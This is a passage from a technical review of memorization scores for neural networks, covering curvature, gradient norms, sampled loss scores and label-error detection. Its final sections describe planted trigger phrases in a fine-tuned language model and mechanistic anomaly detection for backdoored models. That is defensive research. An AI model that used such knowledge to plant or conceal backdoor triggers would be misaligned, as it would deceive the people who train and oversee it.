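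### Copied images in diffusion models

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests input-loss curvature on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models can reproduce training images, and checking for such copies measures memorization more directly than a classifier's labels do. Sule and colleagues trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images from ImageNet or CelebA, a collection of faces. They generated 10,000 images from each model and counted an output as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to any other.

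The average curvature over the training images rose during training, along with the share of copies. Curvature began rising before copying started, so it could not mark the onset by itself. The gap in average curvature between training and validation images was a better signal. On CelebA, this gap opened at about the point where copying accelerated. On ImageNet, the validation loss kept falling throughout training, so it could not be used to detect copying.

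The results for individual images were weaker. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. But once a model reproduced every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how many times it appeared in the output. Averages over the whole training set can hide this problem, as could the 50 bins in the earlier study.

Sule and colleagues also considered a counterfactual measure, the change in an image's log-probability when it is left out of training. They derived a bound on this change whose leading term is the curvature of the model trained without the image, multiplied by the squared distance to the nearest other training image. They then retrained two models without their ten most memorized images. For most of training, the curvature at those images roughly followed the difference in loss between the full and retrained models, but it no longer did so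 when the models were heavily overfitted. They describe the bound as a plausibility argument and note that they tested only two datasets. Computing the bound also requires retraining, which removes most of the savings in compute.

### Comparing networks with and without an example

Laplace sample information (LSI) measures how much the parameters change when an example is left out. *Laplace Sample Information* (Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) computes it as follows.

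1. Train a network on all the data to get parameters w₀.
2. Train it again without example i to get parameters w₋ᵢ.
3. Around each solution, place a Gaussian distribution whose covariance, Σ or Σ₋ᵢ, is the inverse Hessian of the total training loss, including any regularization. This is the Laplace approximation.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians.

With d parameters, the result is

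LSIᵢ = ½ [ tr(Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹Σ) − d + (w₋ᵢ − w₀)ᵀ Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹ (w₋ᵢ − w₀) + ln(det Σ₋ᵢ / det Σ) ].

The quadratic term measures how far the parameters moved, giving more weight to directions in which the loss is steep. In the earlier model that estimates the average of n measurements, removing measurement i moves the estimate by rᵢ/(n − 1), and LSI is approximately rᵢ²/(2n), which is half the variance score at β = 1.

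Inverting a full Hessian is impractical for a large network, so Kaiser and colleagues kept only its diagonal. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the one from the full Hessian. To avoid retraining a whole network for every example, they retrained only a small classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network. On 400 CIFAR-10 images, the scores from this shortcut had a rank correlation of 0.93 with LSI computed for all the parameters of a small convolutional network. The shortcut reduced computation by a factor of at least 1,000, but it cannot detect memorization in the fixed layers.

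When they changed the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of chest X-rays, the mislabeled images had much higher LSI on average than the correctly labeled ones, although the two groups overlapped. Errors made by human labelers raised LSI less than random changes did. This makes sense, because calling a dog a deer conflicts less with the other images than calling it an airplane. LSI also depends on dataset size. Scores on a fifth of CIFAR-10 were about ten times as high as on the full dataset.

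### Memorized text

Kaiser and colleagues also applied LSI to film reviews labeled as positive or negative. Mislabeled reviews scored higher than correctly labeled ones. Meaningless filler text with random labels scored in between, so LSI does not simply measure whether an example is useless.

*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) uses each text's internal representation instead of gradient norms or curvature. The method interrupts training when the median loss has fallen substantially, typically by 95%, and checks whether each text's representation fits its label. If training continues, the model is likely to memorize the texts whose representations do not fit.

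Both experiments concern memorized labels, which differ from passages that a model can recite. A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 has a total loss of about 0.5, whether it is reciting a unique document or continuing a simple number sequence. The error norm is equally low for both. Curvature might still distinguish them, but testing this would require passages of both kinds with matched losses. The experiment by Merullo and colleagues on recited text used K-FAC, which approximates curvature averaged over the data and ranks directions in the weights rather than individual passages.

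### Costs, access and failures

The compute figures in the table are based on ten classes, ten random vectors for each curvature estimate, and ten networks for GraNd and EL2N. They exclude training unless stated. Input-loss curvature takes little compute at one checkpoint, but measuring it at all 300 epochs, as Garg and colleagues did for CIFAR, takes 9,900 forward passes per image, more than the 7,500 for the sampled Inception-v1 scores.

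| Score | Forward passes per example | Access needed | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after training | 1 | Labels | Low for both easy and memorized examples |
| Cumulative loss | None extra | Labels, training history | High for examples the network never learns |
| GraNd | 30 | Labels, ten partly trained networks | Follows input length before training; no correlation with memorization scores on CIFAR-100 |
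| EL2N | 10 | Labels, ten partly trained networks | Adds little to the loss for a single network; no correlation with memorization scores on CIFAR-100 |
| Hessian trace | 21 | Labels | Positive and negative curvature cancel; ignores other examples |
| Fisher trace | 21 | No labels | Does not depend on the recorded label; ignores other examples |
| Input-loss curvature | 33 per checkpoint | Labels, checkpoints | Falls late in training; does not predict how often a diffusion model copies an image |
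| LSI | One retraining of a small classifier | Labels, retraining, pretrained features | Misses memorization in the fixed layers |

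## What sampling adds to curvature and gradient norm

If every example's loss is quadratic near the trained parameters, both sampled scores have exact formulas that use the same gradients and second derivatives as the curvature and gradient-norm scores. The formulas show that sampling can add information about how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter direction, and about how the loss behaves far enough from the trained parameters that the quadratic approximation fails.

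### The scores for a quadratic loss

Suppose that w₀ is a minimum of the training loss, and write δ for the displacement w − w₀. The quadratic approximation to one example's loss is

ℓᵢ(w₀ + δ) = ℓᵢ(w₀) + gᵢᵀδ + ½ δᵀHᵢδ,

where gᵢ and Hᵢ are that example's gradient and Hessian. At a minimum the gradients sum to zero, so they drop out of the localized posterior. What remains is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

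S = ( β Σₖ Hₖ + γI )⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. S is large in directions where the summed loss is flat and small where it is steep.

Under this Gaussian, gᵢᵀδ averages to zero and δᵀHᵢδ averages to tr(HᵢS). The mean score is therefore

mᵢ = (β/2) tr(HᵢS).

For the variance score, gᵢᵀδ has variance gᵢᵀSgᵢ and ½δᵀHᵢδ has variance ½ tr((HᵢS)²). The two are uncorrelated, because replacing δ with −δ reverses the sign of one and leaves the other unchanged. Adding the variances gives

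vᵢ = gᵢᵀSgᵢ + ½ tr((HᵢS)²),

a gradient term plus a curvature term.

The eigenvectors of the average loss's Hessian make the comparison with the Hessian trace easier. Let μⱼ be the curvature of the average loss along eigenvector j, and let hᵢⱼ be the curvature of example i's own loss along it. Then

tr Hᵢ = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ and mᵢ = (β/2) Σⱼ hᵢⱼ / (nβμⱼ + γ).

The Hessian trace counts an example's curvature equally in every direction, whereas the mean score counts it more where the average loss is flat.

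This difference disappears when γ is much larger than every nβμⱼ. In that case S is close to I/γ, and

mᵢ ≈ (β/2γ) tr Hᵢ and vᵢ ≈ ‖gᵢ‖²/γ.

The curvature term of the variance shrinks as 1/γ², so the gradient term dominates unless the gradient is zero. With a pull this strong, the mean score ranks examples by Hessian trace and the variance score ranks them by gradient norm. The sampler therefore uses thousands of forward passes to reproduce rankings that take 21 passes for the Hessian trace and three for the gradient norm.

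The published Inception-v1 settings may be close to this regime. With those settings, the loss and the pull are equally strong along a direction where the average loss has curvature 200, and directions with average curvature far below 200 all get nearly the same weight. Within the quadratic approximation, the sampled scores can therefore differ much from scores based on curvature and gradient norm only for examples whose curvature or gradient lies partly in directions with higher average curvature.

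The formulas also require w₀ to be a minimum. If the gradient there is not zero, the mean score can be negative while the variance score stays positive, as in Cai's example of a purely linear loss.

Linear regression gives the formulas a familiar meaning. If the loss is ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² and there is no pull, the mean score is half of

xᵢᵀ ( Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ )⁻¹ xᵢ,

which statisticians call the leverage of example i. Leverage measures how far the model's prediction for an example moves when its recorded output changes by one unit. At leverage 1, the model reproduces whatever output is recorded, right or wrong, which comes close to the everyday meaning of memorizing. As in the earlier measurement example, a wrong label can raise only the variance score, which at β = 1 is the squared residual times the leverage, plus half the squared leverage.

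### One memorized example among 1,000

A smaller version of the isolated-parameter example shows how the pull affects the mean score. Of 1,000 examples, 999 have curvature 1 along direction A, and the other, which is memorized, has curvature 1 along direction B. Every gradient is zero and every Hessian trace is 1, so neither measure distinguishes the memorized example from the others.

The summed loss has curvature 999 along A and 1 along B, so with β = 1 and γ = 1, S is 1/1,000 along A and 1/2 along B. The mean score is 0.0005 for each ordinary example and 0.25 for the memorized one. The variance scores are 0.0000005 and 0.125, respectively. The table shows how the mean scores change as the pull gets stronger.

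| γ | Ordinary example | Memorized example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 999 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.00045 | 0.005 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.00000495 | 0.000005 | 1.01 |

Sampling improves on curvature and gradient norm only by weighting each example's curvature in each direction by how flat the average loss is in that direction. A strong enough pull toward the trained parameters removes this gain. The weighting depends on the rest of the data, so copies of an example lower each other's scores.

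This example doesn't need random draws, since anyone who knows the Hessians can compute S directly. In a network with millions of parameters, S is too large to write down. SGLD is one of the methods that avoid writing it down.

### Self-influence

The gradient term of the variance score is closely related to a much older quantity. Suppose that example i's weight in the summed loss rises from 1 to 1 + t. To first order, the minimum moves by −t(Σₖ Hₖ)⁻¹gᵢ, which changes the example's own loss by −t times

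gᵢᵀ ( Σₖ Hₖ )⁻¹ gᵢ.

This is the classical self-influence of the example, the rate at which its loss falls as its weight grows. Factoring β out of S gives

gᵢᵀSgᵢ = (1/β) · gᵢᵀ ( Σₖ Hₖ + (γ/β)I )⁻¹ gᵢ.

The gradient term therefore equals self-influence divided by β, where self-influence is computed with a damping constant of γ/β. Since β is the same for every example, the two rank examples identically. This is a special case of Kreer and colleagues' result, where the training example and the query example are the same.

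The variance score has a curvature term that the classical formula lacks. In the two-direction example, every gradient is zero, so the classical formula gives every example zero self-influence, including the memorized one. This is correct in the sense that w₀ is still a minimum after the memorized example is removed. But removing that example also makes direction B completely flat, so the parameters can drift along it without raising the loss on the remaining data. The curvature term makes the variance score sensitive to this change.

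Self-influence does not require sampling either. EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian one layer at a time, and each example then needs a gradient and a matrix product. Kreer and colleagues note that the initial fit requires matrix decompositions whose computation time grows with the cube of a layer's width, that the standard method covers only linear and convolutional layers, and that its simplified form for the Hessian introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Sampling works with any differentiable network and does not need this simplification, but it has the sampler errors described earlier.

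### Confidently fitted examples

A classifier's softmax function, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities, limits what we can learn from derivatives at w₀. With two classes, let p be the probability the network gives the recorded label, and let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). The example's gradient and curvature usually shrink toward zero as the network becomes certain of the recorded label, as with the linear model in the previous section.

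A large enough perturbation can still make the network get the example wrong. The table compares the average rise in loss with the rise that the second derivative predicts, assuming that perturbations move z up or down by 10 with equal probability.

| Probability of recorded label | Rise predicted from curvature | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
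| 0.9999 | 0.005 | 0.58 |

Between the last two rows, the curvature falls by a factor of 99 but the damage by a factor of less than five. For uncertain predictions, the quadratic approximation instead overestimates the damage, because the true loss grows only linearly once the network is badly wrong.

These errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network gives a memorized label a probability of 0.9999 and an ordinary label 0.9, and the same perturbations move the memorized example's log-odds up or down by 10 and the ordinary example's by 0.5. The quadratic formula predicts average rises in loss of 0.005 for the memorized example and 0.011 for the ordinary one, so it ranks the ordinary example first. The actual rises are 0.58 and 0.011. If both labels had the same probability, the derivatives would have shrunk by about the same factor and the quadratic ranking would have been right. Part of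 sampling's advantage should therefore vanish when comparing only examples that the network fits equally well.

The perturbations also have to be large enough to change the network's prediction. At p = 0.9999 the log-odds are 9.2, and the network keeps predicting the recorded label until they fall by that much. Low-loss draws can lower the log-odds of an isolated example this far, because a loss increase of 0.58 on one example in 10,000 raises the average loss by only 0.00006.

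### A hand-built network that memorizes one input

*Interpreting Complexity* presents a small network in which, according to the essay, the loss on a memorized input jumps discontinuously. The network has two hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Its output is

f(x) = a · ReLU(x − x₀ + κ) − a · ReLU(x − x₀ − κ),

where x₀ is the memorized input, and the units' biases place their switching points at a distance κ on either side of it. The network is supposed to output a target T at x₀ and zero elsewhere. Setting a = T/κ gives the right output at x₀.

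Apart from the question of the jump, the construction has an error. For inputs below x₀ − κ, both units are off and the output is zero, as intended. Above x₀ + κ, both units are on and their difference is 2aκ, not the zero claimed in the essay, so the network outputs 2T for every larger input. This makes the function a step rather than a window. A window needs a third unit, for instance with weights a, −2a and a on units that switch on at x₀ − κ, x₀ and x₀ + κ.

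If a stays fixed, the output at x₀ is aκ for both positive and negative κ, so the squared error is (T − aκ)², a parabola with no jump when κ becomes negative and the switching points trade places. In the essay, the output at x₀ flips from T to −T at that point, and the squared error jumps from 0 to 4T². This happens only if we reset a to T/|κ| at every κ, which sends a to infinity as κ approaches zero, so crossing zero is not a small step in parameter space.

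With T = 1 and κ = 0.01, a is 100 and the loss is (1 − 100κ)². Its gradient is zero at the exact fit, so a gradient score would miss the example, as the essay says. But its second derivative with respect to κ is 20,000, so a Hessian score would detect the example. The quadratic formula is exact along this path.

The case for sampling is stronger when only the bias of the second unit, which switches at x₀ + κ, moves. That unit is off at x₀, so moving its switching point toward x₀ doesn't change the loss there for the first 0.01, and every derivative in this direction is zero at the trained parameters w₀. Beyond 0.01, the loss at x₀ climbs steeply and reaches 1 after another 0.01. The loss and its slope are still continuous at 0.01, and only the second derivative jumps, from 0 to 20,000. But a draw that moves the bias by 0.02 shows a sensitivity that no derivative at w₀ could reveal.

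### Curvature and sampling in Pythia-1B

How much such effects matter in a real language model depends on how far the draws move its weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured this in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They perturbed one of its 128 attention heads or 16 feed-forward blocks (MLPs) at a time, so their results are per component rather than per example. They did this at all 154 released training checkpoints, using the task of predicting the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets.

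As the loss they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the checkpoint and those of the perturbed model. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, with the Fisher information as the Hessian. For a quadratic loss, the learning coefficient estimate for a component is then

½ Σⱼ nβμⱼ / (nβμⱼ + γ),

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher information. Summing the quadratic formula for the mean score over all examples gives the same expression. Under a strong pull the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. When the loss dominates, each constrained direction adds about one half, so the estimate counts directions.

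Ji and colleagues computed the eigenvalue spectrum to see where one regime gives way to the other. They measured displacements relative to the root-mean-square weight in each matrix. In these units, the estimate matched the trace's prediction up to a ratio nβ/γ of about 10. At the last checkpoint, it had fallen to 58% of that prediction at a ratio of 1,000, 28% at 10,000 and 4% at a million. The estimate never leveled off, because the spectrum has no gap between constrained and free directions. The "number of constrained directions" therefore depends on the temperature, and flatness weighting starts to have a large effect only at ratios in the hundreds or thousands.

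#### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues then checked whether SGLD samples preserve the model's predictions. They required, among other limits, a divergence of at most 0.02, an accuracy change of at most two percentage points, and a displacement of at most half the typical weight size. They ran 48 chains of 160 steps at each setting, on five components and the full model at four checkpoints.

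| Setting | Median displacement, in typical weight sizes | Median divergence | Chains that ended within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 1.77, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 0 of 48 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0 of 48 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 3.2 | 0 of 48 |
| γ = 10⁶, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

The middle two rows use the standard settings of a widely used software library. Even these chains had not finished spreading at the smaller step size, because at γ = 100 and η = 10⁻⁵ a chain takes about 2,000 steps to lose the influence of its starting point along a flat direction. At equilibrium, the displacement would be nearly eight times the typical weight size.

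At the weakest settings, the full model's average loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about what uniform guessing among all tokens would give. Removing the loss gradient from the sampler gave 11.6, so the draws at those settings were mostly noise. With the standard settings, the loss gradient had more effect, but it fine-tuned the model on the test batch. The average loss fell below its starting value, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations of component and checkpoint.

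These runs used the ordinary loss on the correct tokens. A checkpoint may not be at a minimum of that loss, as with Cai's digit classifiers early in training.

Keeping a chain within 5% of the typical weight size would take a γ of about 700,000. The loss gradient is then negligible, and the draws reflect only the pull toward the trained weights. By the formulas above, the estimate then reduces to the Hessian trace and the gradient norm. At these settings, SGLD either destroys the model's predictions or adds nothing to those two scores.

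The localized posterior does not require this choice. Ji and colleagues also sampled directly from the Gaussian with covariance S using conjugate gradients, which solve large linear systems using only matrix–vector products. They set the pull to keep flat directions within 1.25% of the typical weight size and raised nβ to 64 million. The resulting ratio nβ/γ was 10,000, which weights flatness strongly, and every draw preserved the predictions. SGLD would need extremely small steps at such a low temperature.

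#### What remains beyond the quadratic

Averaging the loss over a displacement and its opposite cancels the odd powers of distance, so the first correction to the quadratic term grows with the fourth power. Within the limits, Ji and colleagues found that the estimate was almost entirely quadratic. The correction made up about 0.03% of the estimate in the direct Gaussian draws at a ratio of 10,000. It grew to about 2.4% when the draws had a spread of 0.2 times the typical weight size, and to 9.5% at 0.4. Longer chains at a spread of 0.4 gave estimates up to 44% above the quadratic one in one early MLP, but by then the MLP chains had left the region where predictions are preserved.

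Over training, the SGLD estimates correlated with this quartic part (median partial rank correlation 0.50) but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07), so the sampler captured information beyond the quadratic part. However, the quartic part mostly reflected a trend shared across the model and did not identify the task-relevant components that Ji and colleagues were looking for.

The tiny correction is less conclusive for single examples because it comes from a loss averaged over about 5,500 bracket positions. The quadratic approximation could fail completely at a few confidently fitted positions while the average loss stayed almost perfectly quadratic, as in the case of one example in 10,000.

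#### The link to causal effects

To find out which components the model relies on, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. They compared how this effect and the component's Fisher trace changed between neighboring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

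Most of that correlation reflected a model-wide trend. Replacing each component's causal effect with the median effect over all components gave almost the same value, 0.50. The quadratic estimate at a ratio of a million, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to individual components, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect and 0.13 with the median. This is some support for flatness weighting, but the correlation was only 0.09 among the 26 components that Ji and colleagues had identified as carrying out the bracket task. They conclude that these components grew in importance along directions that were already constrained, which increases the trace but not the count.

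At the final checkpoint, a sampled estimate's ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect. At the temperature used, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so the trace would have given nearly the same ranking without sampling. On brackets in natural text, the estimate's correlation with causal effects fell to 0.16.

These correlations do not measure how well a score ranks examples. Estimates for components also need not add up exactly, whereas examples' mean scores do for any set of draws. The joint estimate for the eight attention heads in the first layer was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates because the heads partly constrain the same outputs.

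The design carries over to individual examples. With displacements u drawn directly from the Gaussian, one can record every example's loss at w₀ + u and w₀ − u, then at the same displacements shrunk tenfold. Multiplying the small-displacement rise by 100 gives the quadratic prediction for the full displacement. If this prediction ranks examples differently from the Hessian trace, flatness weighting matters. If the measured rises at full displacement give a third ranking, higher-order effects matter too. Averaging over u and −u also cancels the gᵢᵀδ term exactly, which removes the random error that swamped the mean scores of outlying measurements.

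## Tests on mislabeled images and planted text triggers

In tests on a small digit classifier, an ImageNet classifier and a language model, sampled scores picked out the wrong labels and strange phrases that researchers had planted. But the researchers didn't report gradient norm or Hessian trace for the same examples, so the tests don't show that sampling was necessary.

### Mislabeled digits

The simplest test is in *Interpreting Complexity*, which trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on MNIST, with 10% of the training images mislabeled, until it reproduced nearly all the wrong labels. The network also classified ordinary test images almost perfectly, so it had learned the general rule and memorized the exceptions. As the fragility hypothesis predicts, the mislabeled images had clearly higher mean scores than the others. The essay plots the two distributions but gives no AUROC.

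The author then trained a linear model on the loss traces to separate the two groups. Its accuracy was above 0.95 and its precision was 0.96, meaning that 96% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. How good this is depends on the share of images that were mislabeled, which the essay does not state. If one image in ten was mislabeled, a model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.90, and reaching 0.95 with a precision of 0.96 would require finding 52% of the mislabeled images. If half the images were mislabeled, the same figures would require finding 94% of them. Training the linear model also required images whose status the author already knew, so the result shows that the traces contain the information but does not show that someone could extract it without a labeled set.

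The clustering result needs no such set. The author plotted the traces with t-SNE, which places similar traces close together on a plane, and the mislabeled images formed their own cluster. However, the mislabeled images came from the training set and the ordinary ones came from the test set, so the groups also differed in whether the network had trained on them. Correctly labeled training images would have been a better comparison group.

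The cluster probably reflects something the network learned, and two other observations support this. In an untrained network the traces grouped by label alone, which is the output-layer artifact described earlier, and the mislabeled images separated from those groups only as training progressed. The mislabeled images also started at about the same low loss as the others, and their loss rose higher within a couple of sampling steps.

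Success on MNIST is weak evidence that a score will work on harder data, because wrong labels in MNIST are easy to find. Garg and colleagues' confidence baseline found planted errors there almost perfectly. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of mislabeled digits with less than 1% false positives. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the same method separated mislabeled from correctly labeled images less clearly.

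### Ordinary digits

The author also scored a network trained on MNIST without planted errors. The digits with the highest mean scores were mostly misshapen or ambiguous, and those with the lowest were plain and generic. A log-log scatter plot showed no visible correlation between a digit's initial loss and its mean score, which the author takes as evidence that the score measures more than the loss.

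That conclusion seems right, and the lack of correlation between score and loss may be more informative than the essay suggests. When a network fits a digit confidently, the digit's gradient norm and Hessian trace usually shrink along with its loss. If the losses had stayed quadratic over the range of the draws, the mean scores would have shrunk too, and the plot would probably have shown a trend. The draws may therefore have gone beyond the quadratic range, where sampling can detect sensitivity that derivatives at w₀ miss. Sampling noise could also hide a trend, so the first step should be to check for it with a second run using new random numbers. If the scores from the two runs correlate with each other but not with the loss, noise is not the explanation.

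Nobody knows which ordinary digits the network memorized. It might have memorized a misshapen 7, or it might be using general features that barely classify the 7 correctly. Retraining without the high-scoring digits would distinguish these cases, and it would be quick because the network is small.

### Mislabeled photographs

Adam and colleagues ran a larger test with Inception-v1. They gave random wrong labels to 1,000 ImageNet images, trained the network to convergence, and used the variance score to look for those images. The variance averaged 2.138 for the mislabeled images and 1.112 for normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.958. The mislabeled images also formed a distinct cluster in a map of the loss correlations.

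A variance of 1.112 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.05, enough to change the probability of the recorded label by a factor of nearly three. The draws therefore changed the predictions for ordinary images considerably as well. The variance for mislabeled images was only about twice as high, a much smaller difference than in the isolated-parameter example, where the scores differed by factors of thousands or more.

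The description of this test does not specify where the normal images came from. According to the paper's general description, every Inception-v1 experiment scored validation images, but the mislabeled images must be training images, because the network could not have memorized them otherwise. If the normal images were validation images, the test has the same confound as the MNIST clusters. Networks usually fit unseen images less well, which tends to raise the variance of those images, so the confound may have narrowed the gap rather than created it. Scoring correctly labeled training images would avoid this confound.

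The paper also doesn't report how many of the 1,000 wrong labels the network learned. If the network never learned an image's wrong label, that image would have a high loss and a large gradient, which alone could make its variance high. Ranking the images by loss would then find it with a single forward pass. The label artifact is less of a worry here, since random labels are spread across all the classes, so no class can contain many of the mislabeled images.

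The most important missing baseline is the gradient norm, because the pull in this test may have been strong enough to make the variance score rank examples in nearly the same order as the gradient norm does.

### From an AUROC to a precision

Using a score to detect mislabeled images requires choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the mislabeled images but also flags more ordinary ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) for every possible threshold. The TPR is the share of mislabeled images above the threshold, and the FPR is the share of ordinary images above it. The AUROC is the area under this curve. The AUROC of 0.958 means that a randomly chosen mislabeled image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 23 times out of 24.

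Neither rate depends on how common mislabeled images are, so the AUROC doesn't either. Precision does. If a share π of the images is mislabeled, then

precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR ).

With 1,000 wrong labels among 1.28 million images, π is about 0.0008, and even a low false-positive rate produces a lot of false alarms.

The AUROC alone does not determine the precision, because many different ROC curves have the same area. Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, possibly after an order-preserving transformation such as a logarithm. The AUROC then equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.958 gives d ≈ 2.44. The table shows the resulting precision for a small test set and for the whole training set, both containing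 all 1,000 mislabeled images.

| Mislabeled images found | False-positive rate | Precision with 10,000 ordinary images | Precision with 1.279 million ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 99% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 87% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% | 42% | 0.6% |

Under the same assumption, the 1,000 highest-scoring images in the training set would include about 215 of the mislabeled ones. A random selection of 1,000 would include about one, so the score would be very useful for choosing which images a person should check first. But deleting all 1,000 would remove nearly four correctly labeled images for every mislabeled one.

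The true precision is probably lower, because the ImageNet images that Feldman and Zhang found to be memorized included unusual but correctly labeled ones. If the variance score responds to memorization, many of those images should score high too. They would count as false positives in a search for wrong labels, even though the score had correctly detected memorization. Planted labels don't show which correctly labeled images are memorized, so a test for memorization should also compare the variance scores with memorization scores from retraining.

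### Planted triggers in a language model

*Interpreting Complexity* includes one test on text. The author added several planted examples to TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, each pairing a distinctive trigger phrase with an unusual completion. The author then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model, on this data until it had memorized the planted examples. In a table of examples, the memorized triggers scored above 250 and the ordinary stories scored below 220. Initial loss did not reliably separate the groups, since some triggers had losses as low as those of ordinary stories.

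The essay's scale for these numbers depends on the size of the dataset, so a cutoff of 250 has no meaning for other data. The gap between the groups is only about 14%, and the author noted it after seeing the scores. A convincing test would fix the cutoff on one set of triggers and apply it to another.

The author also tried detection without labels, using an Isolation Forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats points that are isolated after only a few splits as anomalies. The author first scaled every trace to the same length, so the algorithm could use only the pattern of the loss changes and not their overall size. It still gave the triggers higher anomaly scores than the ordinary stories. The triggers' scores peaked after about 100 sampling steps, though the gap persisted for the rest of the run.

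The author concedes that per-example gradients can also detect these triggers, because the triggers look so unlike the stories. The author suggests that the sampled score would do better than gradients on subtler memorization but does not test this.

The test also lacks two kinds of control text. One is strange text that the model handles by a rule, such as an unfamiliar list of consecutive numbers. The other is ordinary-looking text that the model has memorized, such as a single story repeated many times during fine-tuning. If the sampled score measures memorization, it should be low for the number list and high for the story. If it measures strangeness, the order should be reversed. Copies of a text share its mean score, so the comparison has to account for how many times the story was repeated.

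### The missing comparison

In three quite different networks, sampled scores tended to be higher for planted memorized examples than for ordinary ones. To find out whether sampling is worth the computation, someone would have to rank the same examples by loss, gradient norm, Hessian trace, mean score and variance score. No study published by early December 2026 appears to do this.

The closest test is by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They trained image classifiers until the models reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels, some of which were random and others real mistakes by human annotators. They then ranked the same 5,000 training images by several scores. They also fine-tuned three language models to classify text. The table gives AUROCs for the final models. The image columns are for one vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

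| Score | Random labels, 20% wrong | Human labels, 17% wrong | Human labels, 40% wrong | Average of nine text settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.929 | 0.842 | 0.757 | 0.564 |
| Gradient norm | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| Self-influence | 0.912 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.556 |
| Label-swap score | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.723 |

Loss and gradient norm do almost equally well, as expected if both shrink when the network fits a label. The self-influence score here comes from TracIn, which estimates influence from gradients at saved checkpoints. With a single checkpoint, the score amounts to the squared gradient norm, so it ranks examples almost as the gradient norm does. It does not weight directions by flatness, so these results cannot show whether the weighting in the sampled scores would help.

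Li and colleagues introduced the label-swap score, which uses the pattern of the gradient instead of its size. Fitting a wrong label shrinks the gradient but leaves much of the pattern intact. For each example, they take the absolute value of every gradient entry and scale the entries to sum to 1. They average these patterns within each class, then relabel each example as the other class whose average it most resembles. If the example's new pattern is closer to that class's average than its old pattern was to the recorded class's average, the recorded label is probably wrong. On the noisiest human labels, leaving out the scaling lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.784, and keeping the signs lowered it to 0.765.

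The label-swap score needs several classes to compare, so it would not directly apply to a recited passage. But it is the baseline that other methods for finding wrong labels need to outperform. It took 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images on one GPU and needed only the final network. If an earlier checkpoint is available, the loss alone is enough. After two epochs, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, ranking by loss gave AUROCs of 0.999, 0.993 and 0.980 in the three image settings.

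Other gradient methods that use the training history are also hard to outperform. *f-INE* (2025) introduces an influence estimate that accounts for the randomness of training, and the estimate did about as well as TracIn on mislabeled CIFAR-10 images.

Planted random labels are also easier to detect than human mistakes, which tend to confuse similar classes. At similar error rates, the loss had an AUROC of 0.929 for random labels and 0.842 for human mistakes. The MNIST and Inception-v1 tests used planted errors, so sampled scores might do worse on natural ones. On text, loss and gradient norm were only slightly better than guessing, so a sampled score has more room to improve on them.

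The experiment by Li and colleagues would be a good basis for the missing comparison. Under a strong pull, the variance score should match the gradient norm's AUROC of about 0.913 on the random labels. A clearly higher AUROC would mean that flatness weighting or higher-order effects help. Repeating the comparison among examples with similar initial losses would show how much of that gain remains.

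### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Researchers mostly test it on backdoored models, which an attacker has trained to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the same loss traces as the sampled scores but compares them across inputs. The method starts with a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally. It runs SGLD on similar clean data and records the losses of the trusted inputs and of each new input, using the model's own output as the label. A new input is suspicious if its trace correlates only weakly with the trusted traces, because this means the same parameter changes affect its loss differently.

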